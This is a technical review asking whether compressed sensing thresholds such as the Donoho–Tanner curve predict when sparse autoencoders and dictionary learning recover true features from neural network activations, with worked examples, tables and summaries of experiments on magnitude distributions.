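# Do compressed sensing thresholds predict when dictionary learning recovers true features?

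## The recovery problem and why compressed sensing seems to answer it

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a short list of measurements. In general this is impossible, because a system with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many solutions. It becomes possible when the long list is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and the theory gives sharp thresholds for how sparse it must be. Dictionary learning is a related but harder problem, because we also don't know how the measurements depend on the long list and have to work that out from the measurements of many different sparse lists.

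Both problems matter to interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called an activation, and the researchers want to know which concepts it encodes. Many suspect that a layer encodes far more concepts than its activation has numbers. Since 2022 they have used results from compressed sensing to argue that the concepts can still be recovered, and have trained networks called sparse autoencoders to recover them. However, sparse autoencoders are used for the second problem, while the compressed sensing thresholds apply to the first.

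### Activations as sums of features

The shared starting point is a linear model:

y = Φx = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … + xₘφₘ

Here y is the activation, a vector with n entries. Each column φ of the matrix Φ is a true feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. The set of these directions is the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. The vector x is the code, which has one entry per feature, most of them zero. The size of a nonzero entry is the feature's magnitude on that input.

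This is a hypothesis about real networks, with some evidence behind it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives a result close to its activation for a picture of both. Some concepts fit the hypothesis less well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that language models arrange days and months in circles, which no single direction captures.

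Three counts fix the difficulty of the problem: n activation dimensions, m true features, and k features active at once. Two ratios summarise them. The first, δ = n/m, is the number of dimensions per true feature. The second, ρ = k/n, is the number of active features per dimension. (Some papers use k/m for sparsity; dividing that by δ gives ρ.)

When δ is below 1, there are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all lie at right angles and their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent features this way during training. In one experiment, a network with two dimensions was trained on five features. It represented only the two most important features when the features were dense, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

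The smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1 and let y = x₁ − x₂. If y is 1, only the first feature is active, and if y is −1, only the second is. If y is 0, either neither is active or both are. When each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p², which at p = 0.01 is one input in ten thousand, so sparsity makes collisions rare. The readout also has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

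Their next case has three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart, so any two have an inner product of −½. Suppose only the first is active, with magnitude t. Projecting y onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero returns the exact code. If all three are active with equal magnitude, the directions cancel and y is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features using y alone.

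### Two ways to find a code

With two of the three features active, the choice of method starts to matter. Suppose the code is (1, 0.4, 0). Projecting and clipping now gives (0.8, 0, 0), which loses the weaker feature. That feature can still be recovered from the activation y. The three directions sum to zero, so every code that reproduces y has the form (1 + s, 0.4 + s, s). If values cannot be negative, s is at least 0, and the code with the smallest sum is the true one, at s = 0. ℓ1 minimisation, the standard recovery method in compressed sensing, chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the input.

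In practice activations are noisy, and one usually minimises a compromise for each input:

½‖y − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts from a code of zeros. It takes a small step that reduces the reconstruction error, shrinks every entry towards zero, and repeats both steps until the code stops changing. FISTA is a faster version. Matching pursuit instead adds atoms to the code one at a time. All of these methods perform per-sample inference, meaning that they solve a new problem for every input. To learn a dictionary as well, one alternates between finding codes with the current atoms and improving the atoms with the current codes.

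A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single pass. In the plain form that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out, it has two parts and one loss:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc y + b)
- decoder: ŷ = W_dec z
- loss: ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the learned atoms. The researcher chooses their number, M, but nobody knows m for a real network. The code's L0 is its average number of nonzero entries.

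The ℓ1 penalty makes every magnitude come out too small. For a single unit-length atom whose correct value is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Much of the later design work, which Shi and colleagues survey, addresses this shrinkage or the fact that λ controls sparsity only indirectly. A Gated SAE chooses which atoms to switch on separately from estimating their magnitudes. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest encoder outputs, while BatchTopK fixes that number only on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each atom. Matryoshka SAEs require nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves, which discourages narrow features from absorbing broad ones.

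These designs all keep the one-pass encoder, an approach called amortised inference because one trained encoder serves all inputs. It takes little compute, but it is inexact even in the three-feature picture. The correct formula for x₁ there depends on whether the second or the third feature is active alongside the first, while a ReLU unit applies one formula wherever its output is positive, so no choice of weights gets every pair exactly right. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O’Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that the SAE encoder is too simple for accurate sparse inference, even in cases that compressed sensing can solve. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows the failure in an experiment with three features in two dimensions, two active at a time, where sparse coding found the features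 up to scale and the SAE did not.

Shi and colleagues attribute a defence of the simple encoder to the designers of SAEs. If reading a feature takes an iterative solver, the network's own layers may not be able to read it either, in which case we would learn little about how the network works from finding it. The argument is plausible, but its proponents did not test it.

### Two recovery problems

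Code recovery means finding x from y when Φ is known, which is the problem compressed sensing addresses. The usual sufficient condition, the restricted isometry property, requires Φ to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Two different codes with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so under this condition they cannot produce the same activation. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

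Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million features with 100 active at once takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear readout. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two. These figures come from setting the unknown constant in each formula to 1, so they are a better guide to the gap between linear and nonlinear methods than to any real limit. The known-dictionary threshold is more exact. It is the largest ρ, at a given δ, at which ℓ1 minimisation typically recovers the code when given the true dictionary.

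Dictionary recovery means finding Φ itself from a collection of activations, which an SAE must do before its codes can mean anything. The order and scale of the atoms can never be recovered, but this is harmless. The serious problem is that for any invertible m × m matrix A, the dictionary ΦA with codes A⁻¹x produces exactly the same activations as Φ with codes x. Sparsity resolves this ambiguity because A⁻¹x will usually have many more nonzero entries than x. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical theorems that the dictionary is unique when the codes are sparse and varied enough. Uniqueness does not establish whether any practical training procedure finds that dictionary.

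The three directions in the plane show that a recoverable code does not guarantee a learnable dictionary. Suppose every input activates exactly two of the three features, with equal magnitude a. If the dictionary is known, ℓ1 minimisation over nonnegative codes recovers every code perfectly, as above. If the dictionary must be learned, a wrong one fits the inputs more sparsely. Since φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₃, and likewise for the other pairs, a dictionary made of the three opposite directions reproduces each input with one atom instead of two, and with a total of a instead of 2a. A method that looks for the sparsest codes will therefore select the wrong dictionary. This counterexample is extreme, with ρ = 1 and very little variety in the codes.

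### Measures of success

Researchers score recovery in at least four ways, and the scores can disagree badly.

Reconstruction error compares ŷ with y. It is the only one of the four measures that does not require the ground truth, so work on real models relies on it. Cosine similarity compares directions and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A common score is the share of true features whose cosine similarity with some learned atom is above a cut-off such as 0.8. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs learned features one to one with true ones, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it to judge the features an SAE computes, while other papers apply the same matching to the atoms' directions, so MCC values from different papers may not be comparable. Exact support measures whether the learned code has its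 nonzero entries in the right places.

The wrong dictionary, whose atoms point opposite to the true features, reconstructs inputs perfectly, even when the active features have unequal magnitudes. It reproduces an input aφ₁ + bφ₂ with a > b exactly, using two atoms with values a and a − b. Someone who checked only reconstruction and L0 would see a perfect fit with the correct number of active atoms. But each learned atom has a cosine of only ½ with the nearest true feature, so none passes the 0.8 cut-off. The reversed sign matters because a nonnegative code cannot correct for it.

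The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Given the true dictionary and the code (1, 1, 0), the clip-and-project readout returns (½, ½, 0). The directions and the support are correct, but the reconstruction is half the length it should be.

Even two direction scores can give different results. If two true features lie 30° apart and a learned atom sits midway between them, its cosine with each is about 0.97. A cut-off score then counts both features as recovered, while one-to-one matching counts only one. Large discrepancies also occur in experiments. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test in which SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but matched only 3 of 3,200 true directions at the 0.8 cut-off.

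### How the analogy entered interpretability

Elhage and colleagues first made the link to compressed sensing explicit in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks to compress a sparse vector into fewer dimensions and rebuild it with a linear map and a ReLU. They noted that this is close to a compressed sensing problem and listed four differences.

The toy network has a single layer, which makes it much weaker than compressed sensing, which solves an optimisation problem for each vector. The toy model also fixes the probability that each entry is zero instead of counting the nonzero entries, though the two are nearly equivalent for long vectors. Compressed sensing needs a measurement matrix with suitable properties, but the toy network learns its own matrix and often leaves out some features to make others easier to recover. Because its features differ in importance, it leaves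 out the unimportant ones.

All four differences concern how the network itself reads out its features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) have since studied the first in its own right in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, where they prove when a one-layer ReLU readout can succeed. An outside observer also has no access to the matrix, a problem that is not on the list. Elhage and colleagues addressed it elsewhere in their paper. They wrote that if one could enumerate the features, compressed sensing would "unfold" the activations, but that finding the feature directions was a sparse coding problem, and an enormous one for a large model.

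Elhage and colleagues used the theory mainly to bound how many features superposition can fit into a given number of dimensions. If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pm, and the requirement n > C k log(m/k) becomes δ > C p log(1/p), where C is a constant. At p = 0.01, with C = 1 and natural logarithms, that allows about 22 features per dimension. They also noticed that both compressed sensing and their toy models have abrupt transitions. In compressed sensing, recovery of the whole vector changes from near-certain to near-impossible across a line in the plane of sparsity and dimension. In the toy models, a feature switches between being ignored, sharing space with other features, and having a dimension to itself. They called the parallel suspicious and left open whether the two kinds of transition are connected.

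The first tests of whether an SAE recovers true features followed later in 2022. The experimenters drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, activated about five at a time with magnitudes between 0 and 1, and trained a plain ReLU autoencoder on the sums. They were somewhat surprised that the learned atoms closely matched the true directions, for sparsity penalties across almost a tenfold range and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too weak, reconstruction was still good but recovery was poor. In the notation above, the test had δ = 0.5 and ρ ≈ 0.02. At these values k log(m/k) is about 23, far below the 256 available dimensions, so this was an easy case and could not show where recovery stops. The same method gave less clear results on a small language model, where dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly with one another.

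*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and the method spread quickly. Klindt and colleagues give the fullest argument for why it should work, in three steps. First, by a theorem from identifiability theory, a network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying variables of the world up to a linear map, provided that it reaches the best possible loss and the data meet certain assumptions. This gives y = Φx. Second, if the variables are sparse and n is large enough relative to k log(m/k), sparse coding can undo the linear map. Third, because nobody can check the recovered features against the true ones, researchers score them for interpretability, assuming that a true feature is easier for people to understand than a mixture of several.

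Klindt and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. The theorem in the first step assumes as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition, the case that makes the second step necessary. Compressed sensing assumes a known projection, which they call unrealistic, so sparse coding has to be used instead. Their chart of which models fall on the recoverable side of the bound leaves out the constants, and SAEs fall short of optimal recovery even where the theory permits it. The argument therefore depends most on the second step, which has the least direct support because it relies on a guarantee about codes where it needs one about dictionaries.

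Recent papers treat the guarantee more carefully. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) takes it as a premise but notes that it doesn't provide a practical decoder, and trains one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) accepts that features can be recovered in principle and sets out to measure how far SAEs fall short.

### The question in testable form

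To test whether the thresholds predict dictionary learning, one can generate activations from a known dictionary, fix δ and the distribution of magnitudes, and raise ρ in steps. Given the true dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation will begin to fail near the known-dictionary threshold. One can then train an SAE or another learner on the same activations, without access to the dictionary, and record the ρ at which its atoms stop matching the true features. If the thresholds are predictive, the two failure points should coincide, or at least move together as δ changes. To tell a bad dictionary from a bad encoder, one can also run per-sample inference on the learned atoms, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues do. Learning might fail well below the threshold because there is too little data or because training settles on a wrong dictionary. It might also succeed somewhat above the threshold, since a learner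 can use thousands of inputs to estimate each atom, while each code must be inferred from a single input.

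## The threshold when the dictionary is known

Suppose we already know the true dictionary and use ℓ1 minimisation to find the code of a single activation. This method picks the code that reproduces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. When the feature directions are random, theory predicts quite precisely how many features can be active before the method stops recovering the true code.

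### Why the smallest sum is often the true code

Two codes that reproduce the same activation differ by a vector v with Φv = 0. These vectors form the null space of Φ, which has m − n dimensions. The true code x therefore has the smallest sum if every step v in the null space makes the sum larger. For a small step, the sum changes by

Σ sign(xᵢ)vᵢ over the active features + Σ |vᵢ| over the inactive features

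An inactive feature starts at zero, so any change to it increases the sum. An active feature can move towards zero and reduce the sum. If only a few features are active, a typical step mostly changes the inactive ones, so the sum rises. Larger steps don't lower the sum either, because it is convex and would already have fallen near the start of any step that ended lower.

The expression contains the signs of the active features but not their magnitudes, so the magnitudes don't affect whether exact ℓ1 minimisation succeeds. They do affect whether other methods succeed, as the next section explains.

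The three directions in the plane from the previous section show all this on a small scale. They sum to zero, so every step in the null space is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). For the code (1, 0, 0), raising all three entries by a small s adds 3s to the sum of absolute values. Lowering them by s reduces one absolute value by s and increases the other two by s each. Both steps increase the sum, so ℓ1 minimisation finds the code. It also recovered (1, 0.4, 0) when values could not be negative. If they can, lowering all three entries by 0.4 gives (0.6, 0, −0.4), which reproduces the same activation with a sum of 1.0 instead of 1.4, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the wrong code. Knowing the sign also helps considerably in larger problems, where the threshold is higher for nonnegative codes than for signed ones. Sparse autoencoders with a ReLU produce nonnegative codes, so they should usually be compared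 with the nonnegative threshold.

With random directions, the null space is a random subspace, and we need the chance that it contains a step that does not increase the sum. All the steps that do not increase the sum form a cone with its tip at x, and sparser codes have narrower cones. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) gives each cone a statistical dimension, which is the average squared length of a standard Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. (For a subspace, this is its ordinary dimension.) The paper proves that a random null space almost always misses the cone if its dimension and the cone's statistical dimension add up to comfortably less than m, and almost always hits it if they add up to comfortably more. Since the null space has m − n dimensions, ℓ1 minimisation almost always works when n is comfortably larger than the cone's statistical dimension.

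### A sharp transition

David Donoho and Jared Tanner had located the threshold some years earlier by counting the faces of polytopes. The codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Each combination of active features and signs corresponds to one of its faces. Multiplying by the dictionary flattens the polytope from m dimensions into n, and some faces end up inside the flattened shape. ℓ1 minimisation recovers the codes on a face exactly when that face stays on the surface, so the share of faces that stay there equals the share of combinations the method can recover. For nonnegative codes, the same argument works with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle.

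As n, m and k grow together with δ and ρ fixed, the share of surviving faces tends to 1 below a curve ρ(δ) and to 0 above it. This is the Donoho–Tanner curve, the threshold when the dictionary is known. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives its value at δ = 0.5, or two features per dimension, as ρ = 0.558 for nonnegative codes and 0.385 for signed ones. The curve falls as δ shrinks because more features share each dimension.

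At finite sizes, recovery sometimes succeeds in a band around the curve. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, measured the band's width with signed codes and found that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. By their figures, success falls from 90% to 10% over a range of about 0.12 in ρ with 200 features and about 0.04 with 1,600. At these sizes, the middle of the band is already close to its limiting position. In simulations by Amelunxen and colleagues with 100 features, the predicted line almost coincided with the points at which half the trials succeeded.

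### The formula and the meaning of z

The face-counting formulas are complicated. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, found a much simpler one:

ρ(δ) = max over z ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/δ) g(z)] / [1 + z² − κ g(z)]

g(z) = (1 + z²) Φ(−z) − z φ(z)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal, and are unrelated to the dictionary. The constant κ is 1 for nonnegative codes and 2 for signed ones.

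The formula comes from tracking the errors of a fast recovery algorithm called approximate message passing. The algorithm starts from a code of zeros and compares the activation with every atom, which gives an estimate for each feature equal to its true value plus interference from the others. When the atoms point in random directions, this interference behaves like Gaussian noise. The algorithm then sets estimates with magnitude below a threshold to zero, moves the rest towards zero by the threshold, and repeats the process on the part of the activation that the current code doesn't reconstruct. The variable z is this threshold, measured in standard deviations of the interference.

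We can recover the formula by asking when the errors shrink from one round to the next. Measure everything in units where the interference has variance 1, and consider the late rounds, when every active feature stands well above the interference. The estimate of an active feature is then off by the interference plus a shrinkage of z, for an expected squared error of 1 + z². An inactive feature contributes an error only when its interference exceeds the threshold. The expected square of that excess is g(z), or 2g(z) if negative estimates can also get through, which is where κ comes from. The total squared error is therefore k(1 + z²) + (m − k)κg(z). In the next round this error becomes the new interference, spread over n dimensions, so its variance is the total divided by n. The errors die out if that number is below 1:

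n > k(1 + z²) + (m − k) κ g(z)

A low threshold lets too much interference through on the many inactive features, while a high one shrinks the active features too much. The best z minimizes the right-hand side, and solving for k/n at that z gives the formula above.

This reasoning assumes that the interference looks like fresh noise in every round. In simple iterative thresholding it does not, because the estimates become strongly dependent after the first round. Approximate message passing adds a correction term that restores the assumption. In the experiments that Donoho and colleagues report, which used 1,000 features, simple thresholding failed at clearly lower ρ even after tuning, while the corrected version followed the curve. The curve therefore describes an exact ℓ1 solution, and a cheaper or less complete search can fall short of it. (A later section covers sweeps that use FISTA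 with a known dictionary.)

In 2009 the evidence that this formula and the face-counting curve match was numerical, as the two agreed to within the precision of the computation. Amelunxen and colleagues later supplied the last step of a proof that they coincide.

### Two worked examples

This example uses nonnegative codes and δ = 0.25, or four features per dimension. At z = 1, Φ(−1) = 0.1587 and φ(1) = 0.2420, so g(1) = 0.0753. The numerator is 1 − 4 × 0.0753 = 0.699 and the denominator is 2 − 0.0753 = 1.925, for a ratio of 0.363. The ratio is 0.155 at z = 0.5 and 0.282 at z = 1.5, and its maximum is 0.365, near z = 0.94.

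For signed codes the best threshold is higher, near z = 1.29, because interference of either sign can pass it. At that threshold, g is 0.0385 and the ratio is (1 − 8 × 0.0385) / (2.664 − 0.077), or 0.267. So in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 features in random directions, ℓ1 minimisation typically recovers codes with up to about 365 active features if their values are nonnegative, and about 267 if they can have either sign.

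The inequality is easier to use when we know m and k and want n, as we often do. Take 100 features with 10 active at once. For nonnegative codes, the best z is about 0.90. The active features contribute 10 × 1.81 = 18.1 and the inactive ones 90 × 0.0937 = 8.4, for a total of 26.5, so the threshold is at 27 dimensions. For signed codes, the best z is about 1.14, the two contributions are 23.0 and 9.9, and the threshold is at 33. With so few features the transition is wide, so recovery at these thresholds succeeds only roughly half the time, and reliable recovery would need several more dimensions.

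### What the rule of thumb loses

Interpretability papers usually quote a simpler rule, n ≥ C·k·ln(m/k), with an unspecified constant C. Donoho and Tanner show that when there are far more features than dimensions, the threshold on the curve approaches n = 2k ln(m/n) for both nonnegative and signed codes. This matches the rule with C = 2, except that the logarithm contains n instead of k. Because n is larger than k, the rule with C = 2 requires more dimensions. For 10 active features out of 100, it gives 20 × ln 10 = 46.05, or 47 dimensions, compared with 27 or 33 on the curve. With C = 1 it gives 24, at which ℓ1 minimisation would fail more often than not.

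The table compares the rule with the curve in this case and two sparser ones.

| Features m | Active k | Curve, nonnegative | Curve, signed | Rule, C = 1 | Rule, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 33 | 24 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 53 | 62 | 47 | 93 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 1,200 | about 1,310 | about 920 | about 1,840 |

The constant C needed to match the curve ranges from about 1.1 to 1.4 in these examples, depending on both the sparsity and the sign of the codes. For the case in the last row, Barin-Pacela and colleagues set C to 1 and estimated a requirement of 920 dimensions. The curve gives a requirement roughly a third higher, but this is well below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer, so their comparison with linear readouts still holds.

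The rule also has the wrong shape for dense codes. As k approaches m, the logarithm goes to zero, and so does the number of dimensions the rule requires, even though the code is no longer sparse. The free constant C is a bigger problem for testing. If an experimenter sweeps sparsity at one value of δ, some value of C will fit the result wherever recovery breaks down. The curve has no adjustable constant, so the same experiment can contradict its prediction.

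Neither the Donoho–Tanner curve nor the rule is a limit on what is possible in principle, so a learner that did slightly better than the curve would not contradict the theory. Donoho and Tanner note that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make a k-sparse code unique when the directions are in general position, which would be 21 dimensions in the small example. But the general method for finding that code is to search every set of k atoms, and 100 features have about 17 trillion sets of 10. If we ask only for typical codes with continuously varying magnitudes, the optimal limit is lower still, just above k. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) contains an example in which the ℓ1 threshold is about 3.3 times the optimal one, the same as the ratio of the 33 dimensions to the 10 active features above.

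### Typical codes and every code

The curve applies to typical codes. Just below it, ℓ1 minimisation with a given dictionary may still fail on a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of active features. The threshold for recovering every code with k active features is much lower. At δ = 0.5, Donoho and Tanner give ρ = 0.134 for nonnegative codes and 0.089 for signed ones, about a quarter of the typical-case values. As δ goes to zero, the typical-case threshold approaches e (roughly 2.7) times the threshold for every code.

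Most compressed sensing guarantees are of this worst-case kind, and rest on the restricted isometry property. The previous section described it loosely. More exactly, the restricted isometry constant of Φ at sparsity k is the smallest c for which

(1 − c)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + c)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries. If the constant is small enough at sparsity 2k, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, sharpen this by treating the two sides separately. In the condition they use, due to Foucart and Lai, the most stretched 2k-sparse vector of unit length may end up with at most about 2.66 times the squared length of the least stretched one.

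This property is very hard to check for a particular dictionary, since a direct check has to go through every set of 2k atoms, or about 5 × 10²⁰ sets for 100 features with 10 active. For random Gaussian dictionaries, one can bound the constants mathematically, but the results are extremely pessimistic. *Phase Transitions for Greedy Sparse Approximation Algorithms* (Blanchard, Cartis and colleagues, 2010) found that the best analysis of this type needed n > 317k to guarantee ℓ1 recovery, even at the most favourable δ. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that guarantee would cover at most 12 active features. For greedy methods, the multiples of k ranged from 907 to 4,923.

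Requiring recovery of every code explains only a small part of this gap. Even the exact worst-case threshold at δ = 0.5 allows ρ = 0.089 for signed codes, whereas n > 317k corresponds to ρ of about 0.003. The rest comes from the method of proof. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the restricted isometry property does apply to many algorithms and automatically covers noise and codes that are only approximately sparse. It therefore helps prove that recovery degrades gracefully, but is nearly useless for predicting the threshold at which recovery fails.

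For interpretability, the typical case seems the right comparison, because researchers care about what happens on most inputs. But "typical" here means typical when the active features and their signs are drawn at random, independently of the directions. In a trained network, features that occur together may have related directions, and a combination that would be very rare under random draws could be common in real text.

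### Dictionaries that are not Gaussian

The proofs behind the curve assume that every entry of the dictionary is an independent Gaussian number. Networks don't learn features that way, so it matters whether the curve depends on this assumption. Donoho and Tanner tested this with eight other kinds of random matrix, including matrices of zeros and ones, matrices made mostly of zeros, and random rows of Fourier and Hadamard matrices, whose entries follow a fixed pattern. For each kind, they generated both nonnegative and signed codes, solved the ℓ1 problem, and counted a success when the answer matched the true code to six digits. They solved 2.9 million problems in all, with between 200 and 1,600 features.

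For each ensemble, the line of 50% success nearly matched the Gaussian curve, at 512 features for the Hadamard matrices and 1,600 for the others. Statistical tests detected differences at finite size, but these shrank as the problems grew. The largest differences were in small, very sparse matrices, where some columns were linearly dependent by chance and recovery broke down noticeably early. That shift was no longer visible at 1,600 features.

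The threshold curve held even for matrices of random zeros and ones, which is encouraging for neural networks. Any two columns of such a matrix have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while people usually associate compressed sensing with nearly orthogonal directions. The curve still holds because the columns all share one common component, which takes up a single dimension, and the rest looks random.

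Proofs cover only some of the experimental results. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari proved in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) that the curve applies to a broad class of random matrices whose entries include a small Gaussian part. For random rows of a Fourier matrix, *Sharp Time–Data Tradeoffs for Linear Inverse Problems* (2015) describes guarantees that were sharp only up to logarithmic factors, much weaker than what the experiments show.

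The agreement does not hold for every matrix, and nobody had mapped its limits when the experiments appeared. A matrix of all ones recovers nothing, and some specially built matrices do better than random ones on nonnegative codes. Donoho and Tanner remark that all their ensembles have "weak independence" between columns or rows. A learned dictionary might contain tight clusters of related features, such as many variants of one concept in nearly parallel directions. None of the eight ensembles has that structure. With clusters, ℓ1 minimisation would probably confuse features within a cluster before it reached the curve, but these experiments don't show how much sooner.

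### Noise and inexact sparsity

The curve also assumes that exactly k features are active and that the activation contains nothing else. If each feature is active independently with a fixed probability, k varies from input to input. With 100 features and a probability of 0.1, k has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Inputs therefore lie at different distances from the curve, so average recovery plotted against average sparsity will change more gradually than the theory predicts for fixed k. The effect fades as the number of active features grows.

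Noise makes exact recovery impossible, so recovery is judged by how much it amplifies the noise. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, studied the penalised problem from the previous section with Gaussian noise added to y. They divided the mean squared error of the recovered code by the noise variance and took the worst case over all sparse codes, with the best choice of the penalty weight λ. This ratio is finite below the Donoho–Tanner curve and infinite above it, so the boundary is the same as without noise. Their derivation was not yet a full proof, but extensive simulations matched it.

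The amplification grows quickly near the curve. Write n* for the number of dimensions at which the noiseless threshold lies. Their formula then becomes

error / noise variance = (n*/m) / (1 − n*/n)

For signed codes with 10 of 100 features active, the noiseless threshold n* is 32.9 dimensions. The worst-case ratio is about 1.0 with 50 dimensions, about 1.8 with 40, and about 5.4 with 35. So a noisy system can have more than n* dimensions and still return poor codes, and an experiment that scores recovery by a fixed error cut-off will record failures when the number of dimensions is still somewhat above n*.

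Real codes may also have many tiny entries instead of exact zeros. Donoho and colleagues cite work by Xu and Hassibi on codes that are sparse except for a small perturbation, where the natural boundary for stable recovery is the same curve.

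## How the distribution of feature magnitudes moves the threshold

The Donoho–Tanner curve gives the recovery threshold for exact ℓ1 minimisation, which depends on how many features are active but not on how strongly they are active. Few other recovery methods have this property. For some, changing the distribution of magnitudes can double the number of features recovered, but with noise the same change can make recovery worse. Sparse autoencoders do not perform exact ℓ1 minimisation, so we need to know how magnitudes are likely to affect them.

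### Why exact ℓ1 minimisation ignores magnitudes

The null-space argument in the previous section depends only on which features are active and on their signs. The magnitudes determine how far a step can go before an active entry changes sign, but very small steps are enough to decide whether the method works. Two codes with the same active features and the same signs therefore succeed or fail together. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) also notes this. A barely active feature counts as much toward k as a strong one, so an activation with 10 strong features and 300 faint ones has k = 310.

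Approximate message passing has the same threshold, even though it works in rounds and the magnitudes affect its early rounds. Donoho and colleagues prove this within their theory of how the error changes from round to round. The error after each round is a concave function of the error before it, so the error shrinks by the smallest proportion when it is already close to zero. If it shrinks there, it also shrinks when it is larger. When the error is close to zero, every active feature is much larger than the interference, whatever its magnitude, so the magnitudes don't affect the threshold.

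Experiments tested the result on signed codes with 2,000 features, at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, for 20 values of ρ within 0.1 of the curve. The nonzero values were uniform between −1 and 1, exactly ±1, Gaussian, or Cauchy. The success rates were nearly the same for all four distributions. The Cauchy case is the most demanding because it occasionally produces enormous values and its infinite variance puts it outside the theorem.

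### Fifteen algorithms and seven distributions

Sturm (2011), in *Sparse Vector Distributions and Recovery from Compressed Sensing*, measured how much magnitudes matter for other methods. He tested fifteen algorithms on noiseless problems with 400 features and random dictionaries, running 50 trials for each combination of 16 values of δ (up to 0.54) and 30 values of ρ. He drew the nonzero values from seven distributions. The Laplacian, normal and uniform distributions often produce values close to zero, the Laplacian most often. Three two-humped distributions produce fewer small values, and the last distribution produces only ±1. In his main comparisons, he counted a trial as a success only if the algorithm found exactly the right set of active features.

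The table gives the ρ up to which recovery was perfect at δ ≈ 0.54.

| Method | Equal magnitudes | Laplacian magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Greedy selection | 0.22 | 0.44 |

At this δ, the curve for signed codes lies at about 0.41. It marks 50% success, so with only 400 features we would expect perfect recovery to end somewhat earlier. The small drop for ℓ1 minimisation is only one step in Sturm's grid of ρ values, which were about 0.033 apart, so it may not contradict the theory. The solver's limited precision on very small entries may also contribute to the drop. The figure for the greedy method rose by about seven steps.

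These figures may describe either of two greedy methods. Sturm attributes them in the text to orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and then refits all the chosen values by least squares. The plot's caption instead names probabilistic OMP, which usually chooses at random between the two best-matching atoms, tries up to ten times and keeps the best fit. If the figures come from this variant, they may overstate how well plain OMP performs. Both methods were among the three most sensitive to the distribution.

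Eight of the fifteen algorithms performed better when more values were concentrated near zero, so Laplacian codes were the easiest for them and ±1 codes the hardest. Three algorithms showed the reverse order. One of them, GPSR, solves the penalised ℓ1 problem with a fixed weight λ, which probably explains its trouble with small values. ℓ1 minimisation and approximate message passing performed best when magnitudes were equal or nearly equal, while greedy selection and minimising a smoothed count of nonzero entries worked best when many magnitudes were small.

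Karahanoglu and Erdogan (2012) found the same pattern in *Online Recovery Guarantees and Analytical Results for OMP*, using 250 features and 200 trials per setting. OMP did better than ℓ1 minimisation on Gaussian values and much worse on ±1 values. They accepted any code within 1% of the true one, which is more lenient than Sturm's test. Still, the agreement between the two experiments suggests that the advantage of greedy methods on Gaussian values is real.

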